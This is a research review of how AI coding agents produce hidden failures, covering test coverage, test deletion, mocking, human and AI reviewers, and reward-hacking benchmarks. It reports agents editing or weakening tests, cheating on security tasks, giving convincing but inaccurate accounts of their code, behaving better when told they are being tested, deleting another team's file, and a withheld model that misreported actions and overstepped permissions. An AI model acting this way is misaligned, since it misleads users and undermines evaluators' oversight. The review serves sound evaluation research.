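Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, examined 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents in Java and Python projects. Of those that changed the program itself, 50.4% left the tests unchanged. For a smaller set of merged pull requests, they also ran the projects' tests to see which added lines the tests executed.

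Tests were less likely to run added lines that handle errors than added lines in general. In Python, tests missed 81% of the added lines inside error handlers, while the figure for all classified added lines works out at about 65%. They missed 90% of added `continue` statements, which move a loop on to its next item and which a script would use to skip a row. In Java, tests missed 86% of the added lines in error handlers and about 28% overall, though the 86% comes from 43 lines.

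A catch-all handler in the payments script would therefore be in a part of the code that tests often miss. The study doesn't show that agents use such handlers to hide failures. It also had no human comparison, so it can't show that agents test these handlers less than people do. Programmers have long neglected tests too. In half of the 61 Java projects in an older study, fewer than a quarter of the bug-fixing changes touched a test.

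Agents' use of mocks gives some support to the suspicion that they prefer tests that pass easily. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined more than 1.2 million changes made in 2025 to 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Among the changes that touched tests, 36% of those by agents added a mock, compared with 26% of the others. The study identified mocks by looking for new names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake", and 94 of 100 cases checked by hand were correct.

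A ten-point difference in mock use is notable, but it doesn't establish a difference in hidden failures. Some of those mocks will be sensible, and a change that adds more test code is more likely to include a mock. Hora and Robbes say tests with mocks may be easier to generate but worse at checking how real components interact. They did not measure whether the mocked tests missed any faults.

The strongest evidence against the idea that agents routinely get rid of inconvenient tests comes from Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*. They compared 18,375 merged pull requests that showed traces of a coding agent with 95,759 that didn't, all from 391 Java projects. They made the comparison within each project and adjusted for the size of the change. This matters because agents were more common in projects where people changed tests less often. With all the projects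 pooled, the two groups changed tests about equally often, which hid a clear difference inside the typical project:

| In a typical project | With an agent | Without a detectable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that change any tests | 55.0% | 45.8% |
| Test-only pull requests that delete a test | 4.6% | 8.1% |
| Mixed pull requests that delete a test of the code they change | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| Mixed pull requests that delete some other test | 4.6% | 7.2% |

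A mixed pull request changes both tests and the program. Agents were less likely to modify existing tests and more likely to add new ones. A smaller share of the tests they added lacked an explicit check of the result (6.4% against 10.6%).

For the payments script, the case to worry about is an agent that changes the code, sees a test of that code fail, and deletes the test. In the third row of the table, which covers this case, agents still do better than people, but by the smallest margin. Developers also deleted tests long before agents existed. A 2012 study of six Java programs found that they deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the code being tested had been removed.

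An agent can also keep a test but remove the checks that can make it fail. Milanese and colleagues found that 0.79% of the tests modified with an agent lost their last explicit check, compared with 0.49% of those modified without one. Most of these losses came from a few projects, and some may have been harmless because the check was moved elsewhere. They conclude that they can't tell from their data whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do.

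Milanese and colleagues also found no clear difference in mocks, which seems to conflict with Hora and Robbes's finding that agents use more. But the two studies measured different things in different languages. Milanese and colleagues counted the calls that create a mock inside each new test, and compared tests of similar length in the same project. Their estimate is also too imprecise to rule out that agents use somewhat more mocks. The extra mocks that Hora and Robbes found may partly reflect which projects use agents, or how much test code agents write.

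Dipongkor and colleagues did find some agents deleting many tests. In Java pull requests where coverage was incomplete and the agent's test changes didn't improve it, agents deleted 82 tests and added 31. But this group has fewer than 41 pull requests, so a few big clean-ups could account for the total.

Milanese and colleagues studied only merged pull requests, so reviewers may have already rejected the worst ones, just as maintainers in the SWE-bench experiment would have rejected about half of the passing changes. The results therefore describe agents together with the people who direct and review them. Most of the projects were small, with a median of three GitHub stars. The group without a detectable agent probably includes some work by agents that left no trace.

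Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark result that fits the selection argument better than any of their own. Shang and colleagues (2026) tested how well three coding agents update old tests after a program changes. The agents could repair tests that failed. They did worst on tests that still passed but didn't check the new behaviour, because failures drive an agent's loop. If the payments script gained support for refunds, an old test that doesn't cover refunds would keep passing, and an agent would see no failure prompting it to update the test.

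### After a project adopts AI tools

By February 2026, between 22% and 29% of about 128,000 active GitHub projects showed traces of coding agents. If agents left many hidden failures, one might expect projects to get worse after adopting them.

Milanese and colleagues summarise a study by He and colleagues (2026) of projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. The study compared changes in these projects with changes over the same period in similar projects that hadn't adopted it. For example, if warnings rose by 50 in the adopting projects and by 20 in the others, the method would attribute 30 of the extra warnings to Cursor. The study found that development sped up a lot, but only temporarily. Code complexity and warnings from static analysis, which looks for suspicious code without running it, rose and stayed up.

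This is stronger evidence of causation than a simple before-and-after comparison, though a project may adopt Cursor just as it enters a busy phase. The evidence is also about maintainability rather than correctness. A static analyser might flag a catch-all exception handler, but it would also flag clumsy code that gives the right result.

Later repairs are a more direct sign of faults. According to Dipongkor and colleagues, an earlier study of 567 pull requests by agents found that people had to revise 45.1% of the merged ones. Many revisions have nothing to do with hidden failures, and a revision shows that somebody looked at the code. Sawada and colleagues (2026) found that files generated by agents received less maintenance than files written by people. That could mean the agents' files had fewer faults, or that fewer people had noticed the faults.

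Companies have reported more serious trouble. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, quotes a Financial Times report that Amazon's online retail business called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages, some of them tied to AI coding tools. An outage is visible, but the change that caused it may have passed every check. We can't infer that the tools made outages more likely without knowing how many changes Amazon made with and without them.

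### The missing number of attempts

None of these studies shows how many attempts came before each accepted change. A pull request could look the same whether the developer accepted the first attempt or the thirtieth, because rejected attempts often don't appear in it. The data can therefore show that agents sometimes hide failures, but not whether regenerating the code made this more common.

The overall rate of hidden failures in a project doesn't show whether regenerating code selects for them. Suppose 2% of accepted changes hide a failure. If the rate is 2% however many attempts a change took, regenerating is harmless. But the same average could come from a rate of 1% among the 90% of changes that passed on the first attempt and 11% among the rest, which would make regenerating a serious problem.

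Session records could separate these cases because they preserve the attempts in order. Transluce judged each session as a whole, and Dongmei Zhang counted the messages after a false report, not the attempts before it. But someone could use the same SWE-chat conversations to group accepted changes by the number of attempts, then run new tests on each group's code.

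## Do people and AI reviewers catch hidden failures?

Tests and error messages filter the attempts in a loop, but a person usually decides whether to keep the result. If the owner of the payments script would notice that 47.50 is wrong, an attempt that skips the row is not a hidden failure. So q, the chance that an attempt is a hidden failure, depends on the reviewer as well as the model and the tests.

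### Noticing a wrong total

A crash interrupts the owner and usually points to a line of code, but a wrong total looks just like a right one. To catch it, the owner has to know what total to expect or decide to work it out, and nothing on the screen gives them a reason to. They could add up three payments in a few seconds, but few people would try with 3,000, and a total that was 12.50 too low would look plausible.

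In *Good Vibrations?* (2025), Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues studied vibe coding through 134 posts on Reddit and LinkedIn, the comments on them, and 11 interviews. They describe a fast, informal style in which people change course only when the result differs from what they wanted. People can catch visible faults this way, but a hidden failure looks like the result they wanted. Fawzy and colleagues, in their earlier review of practitioner sources, recorded 132 descriptions of how vibe coders check code. In 36% of these, people skipped the checks and relied on whether the code ran without errors.

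Writing down what to expect makes a wrong result easier to recognise. In *FlowCheck* (2026), researchers had three AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.7, build and then modify the same four web applications. The researchers compared each version by hand with expectations they had written beforehand, and found 23 distinct failures, with at least one from every system. Nobody tried the applications without such a list, so we don't know how many of the 23 an ordinary user would have missed.

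### Thirty-one error messages in a row

Chou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Building Software by Rolling the Dice*, analysed seven recorded vibe coding sessions, totalling 254 prompts and about 16 hours, and 13 videos of people giving their opinions on the practice. One of the seven coders, who had no formal programming training, spent nearly five hours building a web application with Claude Code and never opened a file. At one point, this person spent an hour sending 31 consecutive prompts containing only error messages. They said they envied senior developers, who would recognise what the error meant.

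This coder was not especially trusting. They complained that they kept getting the same errors, but also said, "I assume the AI knows what it's doing". They let the agent run commands without asking permission, and asked it whether an error was important enough to fix, since someone who can't interpret an error has few other options.

Chou and colleagues call a prompt "rolling the dice" if it repeats an earlier request without adding information. Nearly 40% of this coder's prompts were of this kind, as were nearly 40% of those from a professional programmer making a game. For the other five coders, the share was typically below 20%. Four of the seven coders read at least some of the code.

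One of those four coders checked the AI's work well. When the AI reported that all the tests were passing, the coder suspected that it had written them to pass. The coder printed the program's intermediate values, thought up more unusual cases with the AI's help, and found a bug.

Seven people who broadcast their work are a small and unusual sample, and some were playing up the vibe coding for their audience. The 31 errors were also visible failures. They are examples of someone running a loop and checking only whether the error went away, but Chou and colleagues didn't test whether the finished application worked.

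### Do standards fall as failures mount?

Each failed attempt may also lower the standard a person applies. After 30 crashes, the owner might be so relieved to see a run finish that they check the total less carefully than they would have after the first attempt. This is a hypothesis, and Chou and colleagues didn't measure it. Repeated failure can also make people more suspicious. In one of their recordings, a programmer who couldn't fix a bug by prompting stopped, read the code and repaired it by hand.

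*Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026), an essay published by fast.ai, argues for something close to the hypothesis. It claims that people absorbed in vibe coding enter a "dark flow" in which they can no longer judge the quality of their work accurately. Its evidence is a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which developers using AI tools believed they were working 20% faster but were 19% slower. This error concerns speed, so it doesn't show that people accept worse code after more failures.

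If the hypothesis is true, the hidden share for a single bug would rise with the number of tries instead of staying constant. Suppose 10% of attempts at a bug are true fixes and 20% are plausible wrong answers. If the owner catches 80% of the wrong answers, q is 0.04 and 29% of the attempts they accept are hidden failures. If they catch only 40% by the tenth try, q is 0.12 and the share is 55%. An experiment could test this by showing people the same wrong program after either one failed attempt or ten and comparing how often they accept it.

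### What people say they do

In a survey published in May 2026, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, compared 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professional developers, all of whom vibe coded. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The median answers to five of them were:

| Statement (shortened) | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
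|---|---|---|---|
| After an error, I prompt again instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I usually run the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I test or review the code carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I run the code without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| I sometimes give up debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Non-developers were slightly more likely than professionals to prompt again instead of debugging. They were also more likely to give up because they couldn't understand the code, and this gap was wider. About 45% of professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it, and the only people who said they never check it were non-developers.

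People at every level agreed with the statement in the second row, but they agreed just as much that they test or review code carefully. The second row therefore doesn't show that running the code once is their only check before accepting it. Some people may do both, and others may be overstating how careful they are. We can't tell them apart from the survey because nobody watched the participants work.

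All three groups also had similar views of the code's quality, and mostly agreed that it is useful for prototypes but often flawed. Fawzy and colleagues suggest that awareness of the risks is widespread, but that the ability to act on it depends on experience. In a further analysis, they accounted for how much people vibe coded, how long they had been doing it and how many hours a week they coded without it. Being a professional then no longer predicted any of the differences in checking and debugging. People who spent more hours coding without vibe coding re-prompted less and checked more often.

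### Professionals at work

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) report more reassuring results in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. They observed 13 developers with at least three years of professional experience, each using an agent on a task they chose, and surveyed 99 others. Nine of the 13 carefully reviewed every change the agent made. When they wanted something different, they prompted the agent again or edited the code themselves.

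All nine were working in their own field. Three others, on unfamiliar tasks, let the agent direct the work and didn't necessarily read its code. They still paid attention to its decisions and to what the program did. Two refused to install software packages that the agent suggested, and one used a debugger on code that wasn't working properly. The last developer wrote the code himself and used the agent mainly for explanations.

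Even experienced developers may rely on watching the output when they don't know the area well. The owner of the payments script is always in that position. Reviewing every change is probably a habit of people who could have written the change themselves, so it is a poor guide to what happens when an AI system lets someone build software they couldn't otherwise build.

Thirteen people are too few to support the claim in the study's title. Huang and colleagues recruited most of them through personal networks and watched each for a single 45-minute session, and people may review more carefully when a researcher is watching. They didn't plant any faults, so they couldn't measure how many hidden failures the nine reviewers would have caught. Careful review can catch problems that tests miss, since the maintainers in the SWE-bench study would have rejected about half of the changes that passed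 the tests.

### Wrong programs that convince people

An older experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), did measure how often people accept wrong programs. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The model could learn to make mistakes that raters miss, just as code selected by weak tests can contain mistakes the tests miss. The experiment tested this by having people judge answers a small model gave before and after RLHF.

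For the programming part, Wen and colleagues recruited ten students who knew Python well. The students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a difficult problem, could run it on their own tests, and earned more for correct judgements. The researchers didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train the model on. People in a pilot had mostly judged programs by writing two or three simple tests, so training instead rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem.

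| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that the students accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| All judgements that were mistaken | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The students approved 14.3 percentage points more programs after the model's training, although the programs were barely more likely to be correct. The students spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests, so the extra approvals weren't due to less effort. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote, but afterwards wrong programs could pass all three to five of a student's tests. These programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer small, separate functions, so the students had to rely more on their tests.

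Later work casts doubt on the size of the effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the training code cut off long inputs. In a companion experiment on questions about stories, the model rarely saw enough of the story to work out the answer, so it could learn little besides sounding convincing. When they fixed this and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had not improved it.

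In the programming part, the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the model's answers. Chandna and colleagues suspect that the length limit encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but they didn't rerun this part with these problems fixed, and they didn't repeat the human study at all. The rise from 29.6% to 47.9% is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, and the model is long out of date. Chandna and colleagues still consider the underlying risk plausible.

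The 29.6% figure is more useful here because it doesn't depend on the disputed training. It covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, and these were hard. Even so, competent programmers who had ten minutes, a bonus for being right and permission to run the code accepted more than a quarter of the wrong programs they saw. The owner of the payments script, who only glances at a total, is unlikely to do better on a similarly subtle fault.

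### A second AI system as the reviewer

If people lack the time or skill to review code, another AI system could do it. In *VIBEPASS*, Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested how well models review programs that show no obvious sign of failure. They collected 173 faulty programs that models had written for programming-competition problems. The median program passed 71% of the official tests. They left out programs that crashed, calling such faults "trivially detectable", so every remaining fault was a wrong answer, like the total of 47.50.

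The reviewing model received the problem and the program, and had to decide whether the program was correct. If it decided that the program was faulty, it also had to supply a test that exposed the fault, consisting of an input and the right output. The test counted only if the faulty program failed it and a known good program passed. These are the results for five of the 12 models, with the average for all 12:

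| Model | Solved the problems itself | Recognised the program as faulty | Recognised it and exposed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74% | 83% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 79% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 71% | 85% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 80% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25% | 40% | 16% |
| Average of all 12 | 63% | 71% | 50% |

The average model missed 29% of the faulty programs, and even the best missed 15%. Models that were better at writing code weren't always better at reviewing it. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved by far the most problems but exposed fewer faults than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved far fewer problems. The hardest step was finding an input that would make the program go wrong. Even when Bansal and colleagues told the models that a program was faulty, 86% of the inputs the models proposed were valid but only 64% exposed the fault. For the payments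 script, almost any file would be a valid input, but only one with a decimal comma would reveal the skipped row.

The middle column probably overstates the models' ability. The scores appear to cover only faulty programs, so a model that called every program faulty would get 100%. In a loop, that reviewer would also reject every correct fix. The last column is harder to inflate, because the model has to produce a test that works. On the other hand, Bansal and colleagues tested reasoning alone, and a reviewing agent can usually run the code. But their problems came with precise descriptions of the right behaviour, which the payments script doesn't have.

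How much a reviewer like this helps depends on how hard the bug is. Suppose it catches 71% of hidden failures and never rejects a true fix. On the easy bugs from the probability model (p = 0.5, q = 0.05), it cuts the share of accepted attempts that are hidden failures from 9% to 3%. On the hard bugs (p = 0.01, q = 0.05), the share is still 59%, down from 83%. If the reviewer also rejects a fifth of the true fixes, the share on hard bugs is 64%. A reviewer that catches 85% of hidden failures and rejects no true fixes would still leave that share at 43%.

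These figures also assume that the reviewer is equally likely to catch a fault in any program. If it tends to misread requests in the same way as the model that wrote the code, it will miss the failures those misreadings cause, which may be why review by a second AI system helped little in BOBA. Repeating the review until the program is approved can let more failures through. If each review has an independent 29% chance of approving a wrong program, allowing up to three reviews will let it through 64% of the time.

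A mistaken reviewer can also send the next attempt in the wrong direction. In another experiment, Bansal and colleagues told models that a program was faulty and asked them to repair it. The models succeeded 48% of the time on average, but only 42% of the time when they first had to write a test to guide the repair. The loss came from tests that missed the fault. When the test was good, the success rate was about 64% with or without it.

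## Do stronger models remove the problem?

Optimists expect stronger models to write fewer wrong programs, which would help because reviewers miss so many. They think a stronger model will find more true fixes, which raises p, and make fewer wrong attempts that could pass the check, which lowers q. Pessimists expect a stronger model also to get better at passing checks without fixing anything, and at making the result look right to a reviewer.

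### What each side predicts

On routine bugs, stronger models should reduce the share of hidden failures among accepted attempts. Suppose the check accepts 5% of wrong attempts. If a model fixes a bug in half of its attempts, 4.8% of the accepted ones are hidden failures. If it fixes the bug in 95% of attempts, the share drops to 0.3%. The stronger model would lose this advantage only if the check accepted 95% of its wrong attempts instead of 5%.

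On hard bugs, a much smaller rise in how often wrong attempts pass can cancel the gain from a stronger model. With the same check, raising p, the chance that an attempt is correct, from 0.01 to 0.05 cuts the hidden share from 83% to 49%. But if the stronger model's wrong attempts also pass five times as often, 25% of the time, the share returns to 83%.

Optimists therefore predict that newer models will cheat less, do better on held-out tests, and behave the same whether or not they think someone is testing them. Pessimists predict that the remaining exploits will be more complex, that models' reports will be more misleading, and that models will cheat less in tests than in ordinary use. Both sides can explain a fall in detected cheating, so a fall alone doesn't show which side is right.

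The pessimists also have a reason to expect detection to get worse. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising the hacks a monitor detects can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses. A monitor that works early in training may therefore fail later. The paper's experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

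### From 2025 to the summer of 2026

Early evidence suggested that stronger models do not remove the problem. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes increasingly sophisticated cheating by the newest models of the time on software and AI research tasks. Some changed the tests or the scoring code, although METR had tried to make the tasks hard to cheat on. More capable models also generally cheated more on ImpossibleBench (2025), a benchmark whose tasks a model can pass only by cheating.

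In May 2026, SpecBench pointed the other way, since stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and held-out tests.

In July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute had tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. A week later, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reported on 22 models and 23 security tasks. With an ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. They cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the test system's files. When the prompt forbade cheating, they cheated less, but a larger share of the remaining cheating involved probing the test system.

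These tasks usually end in a secret piece of text that proves success, so a model that finds the text can skip the work. The payments script has no such text, and the rates don't carry over to it. The rates do show that leading models in mid-2026 would still take a shortcut when one was available. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a September review by an AI safety research institute, adds that several sources had seen exploits develop more steps and more complex ones, as the pessimists predicted.

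### Gray Swan's tracker

The best recent evidence for the optimists comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026 as a public record of how models behave on its tests. Its reward hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The tracker covers 20 models. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data.

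Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams share. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

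The figures for Claude and Grok below come from a Ukrainian news story, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
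| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Some of the strongest models available rarely cheated, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that capability always makes cheating worse. But OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest cheating scores, so the difference may depend as much on how these companies train their models as on how capable the models are.

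Reporting the scores to a decimal place also makes the gaps at the top of the table look more certain than they are. If a scenario has only one variant, one cheating run out of five adds 0.8 points to a model's score. As few as four runs could then separate GPT-6.2 Astra from the two Claude models.

### Why the measures disagree

ImpossibleBench, SpecBench and Gray Swan's tracker tested different models at different times, and developers were working on reward hacking throughout. But they also measure different things:

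| | ImpossibleBench | SpecBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an honest agent succeed? | No | Yes | Yes, in ordinary tasks |
| What raises the score | Passing by cheating | Passing visible tests but failing held-out ones | Cheating during a run |
| Do honest mistakes count? | No | Yes | No, unless they look like cheating |
| What being better at honest work does | Nothing | Narrows the gap | Leaves less reason to cheat |

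The same pair of models could produce both trends. Suppose each model tries to solve a task honestly and considers cheating only if that fails. The weaker model solves 60% of ordinary tasks honestly and cheats on half of the rest, or 20% of the total. The stronger one solves 90% honestly and cheats on 80% of the rest, or 8% of the total. The stronger model therefore cheats less on ordinary tasks (8% versus 20%) but more on impossible tasks, where honest work never succeeds (80% versus 50%).

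Ordinary tasks are usually the better guide for someone repairing software. But the impossible tasks resemble the bugs that stay open longest, where p is close to zero and the owner still keeps asking for a fix.

The measured rate of cheating also depends on how hard researchers look for it. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of passes, while two earlier audits of Cybench, a set of security exercises, had found it in 0.3% of all records and 3.4% of successful ones. The audits use different denominators and cover different models, so cheating that the earlier ones missed doesn't account for all of the difference.

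Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that people and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting hacks. The benchmark therefore plants shortcuts whose use a program can detect. This gives a reliable count of how often models use the planted shortcuts, but a model may recognise a planted shortcut as a trap.

What counts as cheating can also be unclear. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra had to play chess against a strong program as a test of "your ability". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. It never mentioned the engine in its final answer. When Hoang added a definition saying that the model's own ability meant its own knowledge and reasoning, Astra played five more games without the engine and lost them all.

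Five games is a small sample, but the change is large. Some of what researchers record as cheating may be a model interpreting vague instructions in whichever way helps it succeed. That doesn't excuse the model's failure to mention the engine. It also gives the owner of the payments script little reassurance, because the owner's instructions are vaguer than the chess prompt.

### Fable 5.2 and the mention of a test

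The pessimists' prediction about tests got some direct support in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong author peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a honeypot, a task with a tempting shortcut planted in it. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

| Model | Took the shortcut, ordinary prompt | Took the shortcut, prompt mentioning the benchmark |
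|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 with or without the added sentence, as optimists would expect. But the sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% and hardly affected Fable 5.1's. A tester who saw only the 7% would think much better of Fable 5.2 than one who saw only the 34%.

peralice calls the work "very tentative", as it took only a couple of days. Measuring this is expensive, so the test used one environment and one added sentence, which peralice chose because it had been the most telling in earlier work. The honeypot was also very obvious and unlike normal tasks. peralice later dropped the post's original title, which had called the model "very, very paranoid", after a commenter raised doubts. Cheating less on hearing about a benchmark could mean that the model hides its habits from testers, but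 it could also mean that the sentence made clear that the shortcut wasn't allowed, much as Hoang's definition did.

The same post has a finding that matters more for code review. On a benchmark that peralice was helping to develop, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, nearly all of them in two environments. Opus 5.5, the next best, cheated in about 30%. When peralice skimmed the runs that the grader had flagged, Fable's accounts of its work were so convincing that the grader seemed to be wrong. Looking more closely, peralice found that the code used slightly different numbers from those Fable had reported, and that the differences materially changed what the solution did.

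For the payments script, this would be like a summary that describes the script as adding up three rows when the code adds up two. An owner who read only the summary would be satisfied.

peralice also gave Fable 5.2 an existing benchmark task with a weak scorer instead of a planted trap. The model exploited it, by moving work outside the part of the program that the scorer timed and by tuning the code to the data used for scoring. peralice's overall impression is that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

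Gray Swan gives both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 a score of 4.1%, but they score about 10% and 30% respectively on peralice's benchmark. The choice of scenarios evidently affects both the rates and the gap between models. If a model recognises some scenarios as tests and behaves better in them, the measured rates are also lower than the rates in ordinary use.

Anthropic has looked for this kind of recognition inside Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a judge using readings of the model's internal activity concluded that in 43% of audit transcripts the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic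 barely estimates the size, or even the direction, of this awareness's effect on behaviour. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the cheating rate for the awareness.

### A stronger model that OpenAI held back

More capable models don't always become more honest. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), which draws on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help but had got worse in two areas. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, at times using outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

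In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Both faults would matter in an unattended loop. An agent that misreports its actions might say it had run a test when it hadn't, and one that exceeds its instructions might edit the test.

This is good evidence against the simple version of the optimists' view, that models automatically become more honest as they become more capable. It is weaker evidence for the pessimists' view, because OpenAI's tests did detect the problem, and GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker about two months later. The change between the two versions probably depended more on OpenAI's training choices than on the models' capability.

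### A low rate over a long loop

Suppose each attempt by a stronger model has only a 1% chance of being a hidden failure. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one hidden failure in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. This applies directly to someone who accepts 50 changes in a row, each with the same 1% risk.

A loop on a single bug stops at the first pass, so its risk also depends on how often the model finds a true fix:

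| Chance of a true fix per attempt (p), with q = 0.01 | Chance that the loop ends in a hidden failure within 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 32% |
| 0 | 39% |

A stronger model helps most by moving bugs up this table. But people also hand stronger models harder work, which moves bugs back down.

Even a perfect test result can't rule out a rate like this. A model that never cheated in 125 independent runs could still have a true cheating rate as high as 2.4%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would have a 70% chance of cheating at least once in 50 attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns more generally that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

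Cheating rates also leave out honest mistakes. In BOBA, the benchmark that uses chains of 20 requests, Claude Opus 5.5 completed far more chains than the older Opus 4.8, and that improvement doesn't depend on detecting cheating. But only about 56% of Opus 5.5's chains had no failure at any point, which works out at a failure rate of about 2.9% per request. At that rate, 50 requests have a 77% chance of including at least one failure, probably one the model hadn't detected.

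Finally, attempts may not be independent. In Vaid's experiments with networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Suppose a similar effect occurred in a loop where every agent can see previously accepted code. Each accepted change might have a 1% chance of being a cheat until the first cheat, and a 44% chance after it. The chance of at least one cheat in 50 changes would still be 39%, but the average number of cheats would rise from 0.5 to about 5.

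## Which changes to the loop reduce hidden failures

The three views suggest different remedies. Someone who blames the loop would limit the number of attempts, or judge the result with a check that the loop can't influence. Someone who blames training would change the reward or, if they can't, try to override the model's learned behavior with instructions. Someone who blames weak checks would write better tests. An experiment that changes only one of these therefore also tests the view behind it.

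### Tests that no correct program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tried several remedies on eight models. It altered the tests for 103 hard programming-competition problems and 349 problems from SWE-bench to contradict the written descriptions. In the one-off version, a single test requires a wrong result. For the payments script, that test might require a total of 61.00 for payments that add up to 60.00. In the conflicting version, the correct test stays and a new test contradicts it.

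No correct program can pass such tests, and the models had instructions to give the description priority, so any pass violates those instructions. In the probability model, p is zero for these tests, but not for most bugs.

The models could edit the tests, submit up to ten times, and see which tests had failed. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off competition problems. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used more varied methods. GPT-5 once satisfied two contradictory tests by writing a value that counts as equal to any text.

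Zhong and colleagues then changed the conditions, mostly on the conflicting versions:

| Change | Effect on cheating | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, competition problems | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1%, o3 from over 85% to 33% | No significant change |
| Stricter instructions, SWE-bench | GPT-5 fell from 66% to 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50% | – |
| Hidden tests | Fell to near zero | Models solved fewer |
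| Read-only tests | Fell, most clearly for models that edit tests | Little loss |
| Several submissions instead of one | Average rose from 33% to 38% | Average pass rate rose from 80% to 83% |
| Permission to stop and ask a person | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12%, Claude Opus 4.1 much less | Small loss |

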